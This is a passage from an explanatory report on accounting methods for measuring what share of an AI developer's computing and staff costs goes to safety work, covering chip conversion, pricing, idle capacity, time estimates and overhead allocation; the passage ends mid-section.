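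Dean and Larsen list capability work misclassified as safety among the problems that worry them most, and note that it can happen without deliberate deception. A researcher who believes in a project will tend to see its capability benefits as minimal. Outside auditors could check a sample of these classifications, but they would have to rely on the company's staff for much of the technical background.

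A narrow definition may also discourage useful work. Suppose one team can make a model more honest by improving its general reasoning, while another studies honesty in a small model that no customer will use. If only the second team's spending counts as safety, a company that wants to report a higher safety share has a reason to fund that team, even if the first does more to make the company's models safe.

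A broad definition gives credit for safety that is built into ordinary engineering, as much safety spending in other industries is. For example, counting only the spending of a car maker's crash-test department would miss the brakes. Leaving out refusal training would similarly omit something that affects every conversation a customer has with the model.

A car maker could not sell a car without brakes, so the cost of brakes is a poor measure of how much the company does for safety beyond what it must. The same is true of what an AI developer spends to stop its model from insulting people when its business customers insist on that. Under a broad definition, the safety share of spending rises whenever ordinary commercial work has a safety benefit, and the figures from two developers won't be comparable if they draw the boundary of safety work differently. The broad definition gives a fuller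 picture of what a developer does in total, while a narrow one is better for comparing developers, provided they do similar amounts of work that serves both safety and commercial purposes.

The AI Futures Project suggests that a regulator could avoid most of the classification by requiring a company to devote a minimum share of its computing to research whose code and results it publishes. It thinks a regulator would struggle to separate safety from capability research, partly because the company knows more about the work. A company that used this computing for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors, so it would have little reason to do so. The minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to be harmless even if all of it went to capability work, and could rise to about 25%.

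Whether research was published is much easier to check than why it was done, but counting only published research changes what the figure measures. A company might keep its best models and code out of research that it had to publish, which could make the research less relevant to the systems that matter most. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for more exceptions. Each exception would require some of the judgment that the publication rule was meant to avoid. Classifiers, monitoring and security would mostly not count, since they are not research.

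Mixed work also matters to people who use these figures to study policy. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) modelled a developer that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. Among the constant-share rules tested, committing to a share before knowing how well safety research works made the outcome only slightly worse, unless safety work also advanced capability. Someone applying that result to a real developer would need to know how much of its safety work also advances capability, and neither a narrow nor a broad total shows this.

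A developer could report mixed work on a separate line. In the example above, it would report 4 points of research that helps only safety, 16 that helps both safety and capability, and 48 that helps only capability. Readers could then calculate safety's share of research computing without the mixed work (5.9%) or with it (29%), or split the 16 points using their own rule. Anthropic has already had to identify its mixed work to exclude it from the 6%, so publishing the amount may require little extra record-keeping.

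## Tracing computing costs and handling idle capacity

Once a developer has decided what counts as safety, it can trace most of the computing cost from the logs of its clusters, the large groups of linked chips that run AI jobs. To turn those logs into a safety figure, the developer records each job, converts its chip-hours to a common unit, assigns the job to a use and sets a price.

### From a job record to a cost

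Dean and Larsen propose a database with an entry for every job a company runs. For a research job, the entry would list the owner, chip type, chip-hours, time window, code and datasets. For a monitoring job, it would also name the model. For a customer's request, it would include the number of tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) and whether the company later trains on the exchange. Many large companies already build software to log computing by project, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

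The proposed entry has no field for a research job's purpose. Reviewers would determine the purpose afterwards, mainly from the code and data. A developer could instead ask researchers to state the purpose when they start a job. Researchers know best why they are running a job, but they can choose whichever label suits their team. If the developer kept both the researcher's label and the reviewer's, an outsider could see how often the two differ.

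Suppose a safety researcher tests a model for deception on 500 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for ten hours, and the developer pays $2.88 an hour for each chip. The H100, an older Nvidia chip, is the common unit.

| Step | Information used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Record | 500 GB200 chips for 10 hours | 5,000 chip-hours |
| Convert | One GB200 equals 2.53 H100s | 12,650 H100-equivalent hours |
| Assign | Test for deception | Safety |
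| Price | $2.88 per GB200 hour | $14,400 |

The developer needs the conversion to report safety's share of computing, because that requires adding up hours on chips of very different speeds. It can calculate the $14,400 without the conversion because it knows the price of the chips it used.

### Converting chips to a common unit

Epoch AI converts chips by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI:

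H100-equivalent hours = chip-hours × (the chip's peak operations per second ÷ the H100's peak operations per second)

An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion of these operations a second. Amazon's Trainium2 chip can perform 1,299 trillion, so it counts as 0.66 of an H100.

The choice of unit affects the safety share whenever safety jobs run on different chips from everything else. A company might give its newest chips to its largest training runs and its old ones to safety researchers. Two hypothetical developers each use 200 million chip-hours for research, split evenly between two types of chip. Each uses 10 million of those hours for safety. The first has H100s and GB200s and runs all its safety jobs on H100s. The second has H100s and Trainium2s and runs all its safety jobs on Trainium2s.

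Prices for the comparison come from Epoch AI's estimates of performance per dollar in late 2025. A GB200 offered 1.76 times the performance per dollar of an H100, which implies that it cost about 1.44 times as much. A Trainium2 offered 4.38 times the performance per dollar of an H100, which implies that it cost about 0.15 times as much as an H100.

| Unit | Safety on H100s, other work partly on GB200s | Safety on Trainium2s, other work partly on H100s |
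|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Theoretical operations | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| Dollars, in proportion to chip prices | 4.1% | 1.3% |

All these percentages are correct, but they measure different things. Chip-hours measure how much of the hardware that safety researchers occupied, theoretical operations measure how much arithmetic that hardware could have done, and dollars measure what it cost. The first developer's dollar percentage is higher than its operations percentage because H100s cost more per operation than GB200s. The second developer's dollar percentage is lower because Trainium2s cost so little per operation.

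The 1.3% is too low for a developer that rents its chips, because Epoch AI prices Trainium2 at what Amazon pays to have it made, and renters also pay Amazon's margin. If renting a Trainium2 cost half as much as renting an H100, the second developer's share would be 3.3%.

Chips also perform fewer operations than their theoretical maximum. Denain and Wu explain that experiments use chips less fully than final training runs, because researchers wait between runs, fix errors and restart failed jobs. Suppose safety takes 6% of H100-equivalent hours and its jobs reach 10% of peak speed, while other jobs reach 30%. Safety would account for only 2.1% of the operations performed. A measure of cost should normally use the hours, because a chip reserved for a stalled experiment is unavailable to anyone else.

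Peak arithmetic speed is an especially poor guide to inference, which includes most tests of finished models. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) compares chips by their memory and the speed of communication between them, as well as by arithmetic speed. This makes a large difference to the totals. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. A developer that runs its safety tests on new chips may therefore understate the computing those tests use if it converts chip-hours by arithmetic speed alone.

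No single conversion ratio is likely to suit every job. *TEAS Bench* (2026), an announcement by EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, describes a benchmark that runs realistic agent tasks on different chips. The announcement reports that the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion ratios. Publishing safety and total chip-hours for each type of chip would be even more useful, because readers could then apply the same ratios to every developer.

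### Three prices for a chip-hour

A developer can price a chip-hour at historical cost, at the price in its contract or at the current market rent.

Historical cost spreads what the owner paid for the hardware over its working life. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. If the 2023 chip lasts four years and runs 90% of the time, it costs about $0.95 per hour of use. The rest of the server, electricity, buildings and repairs add to that.

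This method suits a company that owns its chips, but cloud companies own nearly all the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic use. The cost in these two developers' accounts is the contract price. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid between $1.50 and $2.50 per H100-equivalent hour in 2024.

Contract prices depend partly on when a company signed. One-year rents for an H100 fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to just over $2 during 2024. For a safety project that used a million chip-hours in 2024, a developer that had agreed in 2023 to pay $3.00 an hour for several years would report $3 million, while one that rented at $2.20 would report $2.2 million. Anthropic, by contrast, now pays higher rents for short-term computing than it mostly pays under its long contracts, so pricing its safety work at the short-term rents would raise the reported figure.

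Market rents remove these differences in timing and bargaining power. If every developer used the same list of rents, identical projects on identical chips would have the same cost. But those costs would be estimates at today's rents, and nobody could reconcile them with the company's accounts. The numerator and denominator of a safety share of total spending have to use the same kind of price, so the contract price is the natural choice.

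Even with contract prices, a developer has to decide whether to charge each job for the particular chips it ran on. Suppose half its H100s cost $2 an hour under a long contract and half cost $4 an hour on short-term rental. If the scheduler moves a safety job from the cheaper chips to the more expensive ones, the job's cost doubles even though the research is the same. Charging each job the average price for its type of chip, here $3 an hour, avoids this problem.

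Developers inside larger technology companies may have no contract price for computing. Google DeepMind, for example, receives computing from its parent, which designs its own chips, called TPUs. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.88 times the performance per dollar of an H100, with the TPU priced at Google's cost and the H100 at Nvidia's selling price. A safety experiment at Google DeepMind could therefore show about a sixth of the chip cost of one that used the same number of theoretical operations on purchased H100s. The difference would arise mainly because Google doesn't pay Nvidia's margin, but a reader might conclude that Google DeepMind devoted fewer resources to the experiment.

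Cloud spending and data centre capacity already diverge for the two largest independent developers. Anthropic reportedly spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, yet OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much data centre capacity at the end of that year, measured by electrical power. Epoch AI suggests several reasons, including Anthropic's cheaper chips and a burst of growth late in the year. OpenAI's estimate may also be wrong.

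Comparisons of spending over time can miss growth in a safety programme's computing. The average dollar spent on new AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, a programme that always ran on new chips could double its computing in 1.7 years on a constant hardware budget.

### Where tracing fails

Some jobs have no clear owner. A set of tests may run every night under an account that several teams share, or a researcher may start a job and then change teams. If a developer can identify 3% of its chip-hours as safety and cannot assign another 5% to anyone, the true safety share could be from 3% to 8%. Dividing the unknown hours in the same proportions as the known ones would give about 3.2%, but the developer should do this only if it has checked some of the jobs and found the division reasonable. Otherwise it should leave the hours unallocated and publish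 the amount.

Inference is harder to trace when several teams use the same running model. The software processes their requests together, so a chip may serve a safety researcher and a product engineer at once. Dean and Larsen's record would include the tokens and the access key for each internal request, and a developer could use these to divide the chip-hours. It would still have to decide how to weight tokens read against tokens written, because a model usually needs more chip time to write a token than to read one.

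Suppose a shared service uses 1,000 chip-hours. A safety team that monitors other models' work uses the service to read 36 million tokens and write 4 million, while the other teams use it to read 30 million and write 30 million. If all tokens count equally, the safety team bears 400 chip-hours. If writing a token takes five times as much chip time as reading one, the team bears only about 237. The developer can measure how much time each kind of token takes, but the ratio changes with the model, the chip and the length of the text. The method is therefore partly an apportionment, even though it starts from a record of use.

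Reviewers may also have little information for classifying inference. Dean and Larsen's records would omit the transcript wherever the company has agreed not to retain the data, so the reviewer would know the key, the model and the number of tokens, but not what the model was asked to do.

AI agents create longer chains of work. A safety researcher might ask an agent to find out why a model gives dishonest answers. The request itself uses 50 chip-hours, but the agent then starts 40 experiments that use another 9,000. If the log lists those experiments under a general account for agents, nearly all of the project's cost disappears from the safety figure. Dean and Larsen therefore want each research job's log entry to identify the agent that started it and any jobs or agents it starts. A developer could then trace the whole chain back to the researcher's project and charge it there.

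Charging the whole chain to safety can be wrong if the work changes direction. The agent may find that faulty training data caused the dishonest answers, and then use 6,000 of the 9,000 chip-hours to build a better data filter for all future models. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, those hours are capability work. A reviewer has to assess the later jobs separately, even though a person started the chain for a safety reason.

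Agents may already use more of Anthropic's research computing than safety does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven work made up about 12% of the company's research computing in the week covered by the company's 6% figure for safety. IT之家 instead described the 12% as safety's share of the research that AI carried out, so at least one outlet probably misread Anthropic's post. If EconoTimes is right, agents used twice as much computing as safety research did, and how such a developer treats chains of jobs could considerably change its safety share.

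Better records would solve many of these problems, but they would not show how to divide the cost of a training run that makes a model both safer and more capable. They also cannot reveal computing that the company never logged, so Lifland would have auditors look for hidden capacity as well as check the reported split.

### Pricing at practical capacity

Even with a perfect log, a developer can't trace every computing hour to a job, because some hours go unused. The developer still pays for those hours and has to decide whether to allocate part of their cost to safety.

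A hypothetical cluster costs $7 billion a year, including electricity, buildings and maintenance. It can deliver 3.5 billion chip-hours a year after normal downtime, which is its practical capacity. About 444,000 chips would provide that if each were out of service for a tenth of the year. Jobs use 3.15 billion chip-hours, including 100 million for safety work.

The developer can divide the cost by all the hours that the cluster could deliver, or only by the hours that jobs used:

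rate at practical capacity = $7,000m ÷ 3,500m = $2.00

rate with idle cost spread over use = $7,000m ÷ 3,150m = $2.22

| | Practical capacity | Idle cost spread over use |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per chip-hour | $2.00 | $2.22 |
| Safety | $200m | $222m |
| All other uses | $6,100m | $6,778m |
| Unallocated | $700m | $0 |
| Total | $7,000m | $7,000m |

The $22 million gap is modest here, but it grows as more of the cluster is idle. If another developer had an identical cluster and also used 100 million hours for safety work, but used only 2,100 million hours in total, spreading the idle cost would raise its rate to $3.33 per hour and its safety cost to $333 million. It would appear to spend 50% more on safety than the first developer because it had fewer customers or had bought too many chips. If both developers used rates based on practical capacity, each would report $200 million.

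The case for spreading the cost is that any large cluster has some idle time, because the company can't buy only the hours it will use. The full cost of an hour of work therefore arguably includes a small share of the idle time. Spreading also makes the costs of all activities add up to the company's total. But an unallocated line gives the same total, and readers who prefer to spread the $700 million can do so themselves.

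Idle capacity also affects the total used to calculate safety's share. Safety's $200 million is 2.9% of the whole cluster's cost but 3.2% of the $6,300 million that the developer assigned to jobs. Safety's share is also 3.2% when the developer spreads the idle cost across jobs. In Dean and Larsen's invented disclosure, non-capability research similarly makes up 4% of all computing but 4.3% of the computing in use. Anyone who publishes a share should therefore state whether the total includes idle capacity.

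### The factory rule

Factories have the same problem when machines stand unused. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), whose standards most countries outside the United States use, addresses it in *International Accounting Standard 2 Inventories* (IAS 2). Under IAS 2, a manufacturer must assign fixed production overheads, such as the depreciation of factory buildings and equipment, to its goods based on normal capacity. The amount assigned to each unit is "not increased as a consequence of low production or idle plant", and the company records the remainder as an expense of the period.

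The US standard on inventory, ASC 330, has a very similar rule, which the Financial Accounting Standards Board introduced in 2004. Both standards keep a manufacturer from hiding the cost of a bad year in the value of its unsold goods. If a furniture maker sold few tables, left its factory half empty and spread all its overheads over the few tables it made, each unsold table would appear more valuable.

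Neither standard covers figures for safety spending, but the reasoning applies well because a safety test is no more valuable when other chips are idle.

The IASB defines normal capacity as the production a company expects to achieve on average over several periods in normal circumstances, allowing for planned maintenance. Unlike practical capacity, this average reflects ordinary gaps in demand. If the developer above normally expected to use 3,300 million chip-hours, the factory rule would give a rate of $2.12, a safety cost of $212 million and an unallocated cost of about $318 million. If it expected to use 3,150 million hours every year, the rate would be $2.22 and no cost would be left unallocated.

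Practical capacity is the better basis for comparing developers. It depends mainly on the hardware and its maintenance, while normal capacity also depends on what managers expect to sell. A growing AI developer also has little history for estimating a normal year. Estimating practical capacity still requires judgement about what downtime is normal. Dean and Larsen count downtime as idle, along with spare chips ready to replace failed ones and new racks that have not started work. But a developer pricing at practical capacity has already included normal downtime in its rate, so it should not also list those hours as idle.

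### Long contracts, customer peaks and leftover hours

Idle capacity can be expensive for the largest developers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year, based on the third quarter of 2026. If a tenth of that paid for idle capacity, the cost would be about $4 billion a year, compared with the rough estimate above of $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion a year for the computing behind Anthropic's 6%.

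Long-term commitments are one source of idle hours. A developer that expects to grow may sign non-cancellable contracts years ahead, as Anthropic has. If demand grows more slowly than expected, the developer pays for chips it does not need. That cost results from a forecast about the whole business, so the developer should leave it unallocated.

A deliberate pause is harder to classify because safety is the reason for the idle time, but nobody is using the chips for safety work. If the developer in the example stopped some training for two weeks on safety grounds and left a third of its cluster unused, the idle time would cost about $90 million, almost half of its safety figure for the year. The developer could list that amount separately within its unallocated cost and explain the reason. Any tests it ran on the idle chips would count as safety in the normal way.

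Developers also keep spare chips for busy periods, such as weekday afternoons or the launch of a new model. Suppose the developer holds 250 million of its 350 million idle hours for customer peaks. Because those hours have an identifiable purpose even when no request is using them, it could charge their $500 million cost to serving customers and leave $200 million unallocated. The cost of safety would remain $200 million, because the company did not buy the spare chips for safety research.

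The same principle requires the developer to count chips reserved for safety work as a safety cost. If it keeps another 20 million chip-hours free for urgent tests of new models, safety spending rises by $40 million to $240 million. The developer should include that charge only if the chips were unavailable for other work. Otherwise it could reserve capacity for safety on paper, let capability researchers use it most of the time and still report the full cost as safety spending.

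Some safety jobs use leftover computing hours. A research team may run tests at night on chips that serve customers during the day, with customers' requests taking priority. If the chips are already under contract and no other job needs them, the extra cost is close to zero, apart from any added electricity charge. Suppose 40 million of the developer's 100 million safety hours come from such jobs. Pricing at practical capacity charges safety $80 million for them, although cancelling them would have saved the company almost none of that.

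The $200 million figure measures the resources that safety work used, so it suits comparisons with other developers. The $120 million figure, which omits the leftover hours, is closer to what the company gave up for safety. But the leftover hours are free only if nobody else is waiting for them. If capability researchers have experiments queued that could run at night, giving the chips to safety work delays those experiments, and the company bears an opportunity cost that invoices don't show.

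Job records need a priority field, showing whether another job could interrupt the work, to separate the two kinds of hours. Dean and Larsen's list of fields does not include one. Without it, a safety team with guaranteed chips looks the same in the records as a team that has to wait for customer demand to fall, even though the second team may be unable to finish a large experiment before a model's release.

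## Apportioning staff time, shared tools and central costs

A developer knows from its payroll what each person earns, but few researchers log their time the way a cluster logs its jobs, so there is usually no record of how much of the year each person spent on safety. The developer can assign people by team, have them keep timesheets, occasionally ask them for an estimate, or count the tasks they finish and multiply by a standard time for each. The last method is called time-driven costing.

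### Four ways to cost a researcher with mixed duties

Suppose a researcher on a safety team costs $500,000 a year and works 1,600 hours, excluding breaks and training, so each hour costs $312.50. She spends 720 hours on 24 tests of new models for dangerous abilities, and 480 hours solving 16 data problems for the team that trains the models. The other 400 hours go to job interviews, company meetings and waiting for experiments to finish.

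| Method | Evidence | Safety | Capability | Unallocated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment by team | Organisation chart | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Timesheet with a line for general time | Hours she writes down each day, assumed correct | $225,000 | $150,000 | $125,000 |
| Periodic estimate | Her answer of "60% safety, 40% capability" | $300,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Time-driven costing | 24 tests at a standard 25 hours, 16 data problems at 30 hours | $187,500 | $150,000 | $162,500 |

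Assignment by team takes the least work and is the easiest method to audit. It charges the whole cost of an employee on a safety team to safety, but would charge none of it if she did the same work on the training team. Across a company, such errors partly cancel. If 100 people in safety teams spend a fifth of their time on capability work, and 900 people in other teams spend a twentieth of theirs on safety, the true total is equivalent to 80 + 45 = 125 full-time safety staff, whereas assignment by team counts 100.

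Correcting only half of that error makes the figure less accurate. If the developer introduces timesheets only in the safety teams, it subtracts the capability work done there, equivalent to 20 people, but misses the safety work done elsewhere, equivalent to 45 people, and reports 80. In Labro and Vanhoucke's (2007) simulations of costing systems, improving one part of a system usually made the reported costs more accurate overall, but there were exceptions where two errors had been offsetting each other.

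Timesheets can show how a person divides their time between projects, which is why research funders and tax authorities often ask for them, but they can be inaccurate. *Comparing time and motion methods to study personnel time* checked the timesheets of stockroom managers at health facilities in Senegal against continuous observation of the same people. The managers reported an average working day of 5 hours 40 minutes, which was 1 hour 20 minutes too long. They also overstated the share of the day they spent on each kind of productive work, so converting the hours to percentages did not remove the error.

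Some organisations measure staff time using existing records. *Pragmatic considerations and approaches for measuring staff time as an implementation cost*, a review of methods in health care, lists time diaries and self-reported estimates as the most common approaches, but also describes automated ones that use electronic patient records. An AI developer could do something similar with code changes, job launches and calendars. These would show which projects a researcher worked on, but would miss time spent thinking about them.

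Periodic estimates take less effort than timesheets, at least in a small company. The accounting professor Robert Kaplan and the software entrepreneur Steven Anderson described a bank whose brokerage business had 70,000 employees report their time each month and employed 14 people full-time to process the answers. Their larger complaint was that people report percentages that add up to 100, which *Time-Driven Activity-Based Costing* (Kaplan and Anderson, 2004) illustrates with a customer service department. Hardly anyone admits to idle time, so the survey assigns the cost of that time to the work people report.

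The department costs $560,000 a quarter. Its staff say that they spend 70% of their time on orders, 10% on inquiries and 20% on credit checks, so orders bear $392,000. Under time-driven costing, managers instead estimate two things, the cost of a minute of working time and the minutes that each task takes:

cost of a task = (cost of the department ÷ its practical capacity in minutes) × minutes per task

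The 28 employees can work about 700,000 minutes a quarter, at a cost of $0.80 a minute. Each order takes 8 minutes and the department handles 49,000 a quarter, so the orders' share of the cost is $313,600. The three tasks together use 83% of the available time, and the unused time costs $97,120.

The two methods differ much more in dollars than in proportions. Orders account for 70% of the cost under the survey and 68% of the assigned cost under time-driven costing. A developer that wants only safety's share of staff cost can therefore ask staff for percentages with little loss of accuracy, provided that idle time is spread fairly evenly. If it publishes a dollar figure, the percentages will overstate the cost of safety.

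Time-driven costing can also allow for tasks that vary. A developer might use this equation for its tests of dangerous abilities:

hours per test = 15 + 20 (if the test is new) + 10 (if outside experts take part)

Standard times work for tests that a team repeats on every model and for reviewing conversations that a monitoring system has flagged, but there is no standard time for finding out why a model deceives people. *Time-Driven Activity-Based Costing (TDABC)*, a critique based on a case study over several years, objects that the method's inventors, Kaplan and Anderson, paid little attention to whether the tasks they grouped together were alike, and that measuring the time remains a problem. Kaplan and Anderson also had a commercial interest in the method, since Anderson's firm installed these systems and Kaplan sat on its board.

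A wrong standard time can be hard to notice. The researcher in the table needs 30 hours for each test, but the company's standard is 25. The company therefore charges safety $37,500 too little and records that amount as the cost of unallocated time, which looks like slack.

The effect of such errors depends on the workplace. *Comparing the Measurement Error Robustness of ABC and Time-driven ABC* reports a simulation in which random errors generally affected time-driven costing less than a survey-based system that spread the cost of idle time. Time-driven costing lost that advantage when staff were busy most of the time and divided their hours very unevenly among activities. Both conditions probably hold for many AI researchers, which is a reason to use time-driven costing only for the routine part of safety work.

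### Errors in time estimates

Every method except assignment by team depends on someone judging how long work took. Cardinaels and Labro (2008), in *On the Determinants of Measurement Error in Time-Driven Costing*, tested how well people do this. Participants carried out a series of activities and estimated the time these had taken. The experiment varied four things:

- whether the estimates covered a few broad activities or many narrow ones
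- whether tasks of the same kind came together or mixed with others
- whether participants knew beforehand that they would have to estimate their time
- whether they answered in percentages or in minutes

Estimates were less accurate for narrow activities than for broad ones. Advance warning reduced the errors, especially when the activities were broad or the tasks were mixed. Participants who answered in minutes strongly overestimated their time, which is a problem for time-driven costing because it relies on minutes.

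The first result creates a conflict for developers. Staff will estimate their time most accurately if the form has two or three lines, such as "safety", "capability" and "both". But the rules for what counts as safety differ, and readers who want to apply their own rule need separate lines for interpretability, refusal training, monitoring and so on, where the errors will be larger. Using the second result takes almost no effort, since the company only has to tell staff in January that it will ask for their estimates in March.

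The bias in minutes distorts a share less than it distorts a dollar figure. If the researcher above overstated all her hours by a fifth, her 720 hours of safety work would become 864 and their cost would rise from $225,000 to $270,000, but safety would still be 60% of the hours she assigned to projects.

Later work suggests that the direction of the bias depends on how the question is asked. Schuhmacher and Burkert (2013), in *Traditional ABC and Time-Driven ABC*, built on the 2008 design and had 78 students estimate their time after performing 20 tasks. Some students divided up the total working time. Others estimated each activity directly, as time-driven costing requires, and heavily underestimated their time. *Time Is Relative* distinguishes between asking for the total time for all repetitions of a task and asking for the average time for one, which are mathematically equivalent. A person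 who thinks of a single repetition may forget the pauses between repetitions, which would explain why estimates can be too high in one experiment and too low in another.

Schuhmacher and Burkert also corrected the direct estimates for consistent bias. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the top-down ones if the activities contained different numbers of tasks, and about as accurate if they did not. Without the correction, the direct estimates were less accurate. A developer could therefore ask for hours and scale each person's answers to their contracted hours, but this would hide unused time. Costing consultants dislike percentages for the same reason, according to interviews with five of them in *On the Influence of Task Interruption and Interactive Time Estimation* (2020).

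None of these studies involved AI researchers, and the laboratory tasks took minutes. The studies also tested only whether people know how long something took. A researcher might remember her hours perfectly and still not know whether a week spent improving a model's reasoning was safety work.

### Share-based pay

A developer has to decide what each person costs, however it divides their time. AI researchers often receive a large part of their pay in shares. American accounting rules generally require a company to value shares on the day it awards them and spread that value over the years the employee must stay to earn them.

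The recorded cost of an employee's shares depends heavily on when the company granted them. Suppose two safety researchers do the same job, and each receives 4,000 shares earned over four years. One joined when a share was worth $50, so the company records $50,000 a year. The other joined when a share was worth $400, so the company records $400,000 a year. A safety team that did most of its hiring after the share price rose would look far more expensive than an otherwise identical team hired earlier.

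Some stock awards at private companies pay out only if the company goes public or another firm buys it. The company records no expense until that happens, then charges several years of past work to a single quarter. A safety figure that included the charge would jump in that quarter even if the company had hired no one.

Costing each employee at the average share-based pay for their grade removes differences that come only from when people joined, but it does not make two developers comparable if the share price of one has risen tenfold. Leaving share-based pay out is simpler, but if a high figure looks good, it makes companies that pay mainly in shares look worse than those that pay mainly in cash. The choice matters at a company like Anthropic, whose share-based pay was probably around $1.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The safest course is to report cash pay and share-based pay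 on separate lines, with the same division of staff time applied to both.

### When agents do the work

AI agents are shifting some research costs from salaries to computing. IT之家 reported that Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used a six-level scale from Epoch AI, on which leading means that the model does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at the collaborator level or higher in more than 90% of the research, and did none of it fully autonomously.

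To get these figures, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff and models carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude graded the degree of automation, so a model was judging the importance of its own work. The 26% figure describes research tasks, not money, so it does not show that 26% of research salaries have been replaced by spending on computing.

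Using AI agents can greatly reduce the reported cost of a single task. At $312.50 an hour, a researcher who spends 100 hours on a safety experiment costs $31,250. Agents in Anthropic's demonstration of April 2026 cost about $22 an hour. If an agent needed the same 100 hours and a researcher supervised it for 10 hours, the experiment would cost $2,200 in computing and $3,125 in staff time, or $5,325 in total. The developer would report about a sixth of the spending for the same experiment, and a competitor that still used people would appear to take safety more seriously.

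An AI agent's computing use is easier to trace than a researcher's hours, but supervising agents makes the researcher's own time harder to divide between projects. A researcher who oversees a dozen agents, some on safety projects and some on capability projects, may switch between them all day. According to The Next Web, human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code.

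Interruptions of this kind make time estimates worse. *On the Influence of Task Interruption and Interactive Time Estimation* describes a computer experiment in which some participants were interrupted during their tasks, and some could discuss the duration with others in a chat box before answering alone. Interrupted participants estimated less accurately, but discussion mostly offset the effect. The finding loses statistical significance if two outlying participants stay in the data. A team that supervises agents could still easily try filling in its time estimates together.

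### A single overhead rate

Researchers depend on many people who never work on a safety project, including recruiters, accountants and the staff who run the offices. The oldest way to apportion their cost is a single overhead rate. The company divides its total overheads by its total direct costs, then adds the resulting percentage to the direct cost of each of its activities.

Let *s* be the direct cost of safety, *D* the direct cost of all work and *H* the overheads. Then:

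overhead rate = *H* ÷ *D*

full cost of safety = *s* + *s* × *H* ÷ *D* = *s* × (*D* + *H*) ÷ *D*

The company's total cost is *D* + *H*, so safety's share of it is:

safety share = [*s* × (*D* + *H*) ÷ *D*] ÷ (*D* + *H*) = *s* ÷ *D*

Allocating overheads in proportion to direct costs doesn't change safety's share of spending. Suppose a developer has direct costs of $8 billion, including $400 million for safety, and overheads of $2 billion. The overhead rate is 25%, so the full cost of safety is $500 million. Safety's share is 5% with or without the overheads. If the overheads doubled, safety would cost $600 million and its share would still be 5%.

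Applying a single overhead rate to all direct costs therefore leaves safety's share of spending unchanged. It does change the dollar figure, but for reasons that have little to do with safety. A developer with an expensive head office will report more safety spending than one with the same researchers and a cheaper head office. Adding overheads also makes the share easier to miscalculate. If the developer divided its $500 million of safety spending, including overheads, by the $8 billion of direct costs alone, it would overstate the share as 6.25%.

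The cancellation stops if the company divides its overheads by something other than direct cost. With headcount as the base, and *h* as safety's fraction of the staff:

safety share = (*s* + *h* × *H*) ÷ (*D* + *H*)

If safety has 10% of the staff, it bears $200 million of overheads. Its full cost is then $600 million, or 6% of the total, which lies between its 5% share of direct costs and its 10% share of staff. The larger the overheads, the closer the result moves to the headcount percentage, so a developer like this one could report a higher safety share just because it had built more offices.

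### Activity-based costing

Robin Cooper and Robert Kaplan developed activity-based costing in the 1980s because allocating overhead at a single rate gave misleading product costs in factories that made many different products. Each batch needs the same number of machine set-ups, orders and inspections, whether it is small or large. A rate based on labour or machine hours charges most of the cost of that work to products made in large batches, which then look less profitable than they are.

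Activity-based costing replaces the single pool with one pool for each supporting activity, and gives each pool its own base, called a cost driver:

rate for an activity = cost of the activity ÷ total quantity of its driver

overhead charged to safety = the sum, over all activities, of rate × safety's quantity of the driver

The developer above could divide its $2 billion of overheads into four pools. Its safety teams have a tenth of the staff. Their researchers run many small experiments, so they start 15% of the jobs on the cluster but use only 4% of the chip-hours.

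| Activity | Cost ($m) | Driver | Safety's part of the driver | Charge to safety ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 400 | People hired | 8% | 32 |
| Offices and laptops | 600 | Headcount | 10% | 60 |
| Helping researchers use the cluster | 800 | Jobs started | 15% | 120 |
| Customer contracts and billing | 200 | Customer contracts | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | | | 212 |

The full cost of safety is now $612 million and its share is 6.1%. Unlike the single rate, this calculation shows that safety work needs more support than its direct cost suggests. Small experiments, like small batches in a factory, need a lot of support for their size.

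The extra information is only as reliable as the drivers. Someone who thinks large jobs cause most of the support work could choose chip-hours for the third pool. The pool's charge to safety would then fall from $120 million to $32 million, and safety's share of all costs would be 5.2%. The developer could settle the matter by checking which jobs a sample of support requests concerned.

Some costs, such as the chief executive's salary and the fee for auditing the accounts, have no driver. They do not rise when a safety team runs another test, and any base for dividing them would be arbitrary, so a developer should leave them unallocated. It should do the same with a cost pool when measuring the driver would cost more than the answer is worth, which is likely for a small pool such as travel booking.

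### Central teams that serve each other

Central teams also work for one another, which makes their costs harder to divide. A tools team builds the software that researchers use to launch and track experiments, and a security team protects accounts, laptops and model weights. The security team uses the internal tools and also protects the tools team.

In an invented case, the tools team costs $600 million a year and the security team $400 million. They divide their work as follows:

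| Team providing the service | Tools | Security | Safety | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, $600m | – | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Security, $400m | 30% | – | 10% | 60% |

Accountants have three standard methods for this. The direct method ignores the work that the two teams do for each other. It divides the tools team's cost only between safety and others, in the ratio 10 to 70, and the security team's cost in the ratio 10 to 60:

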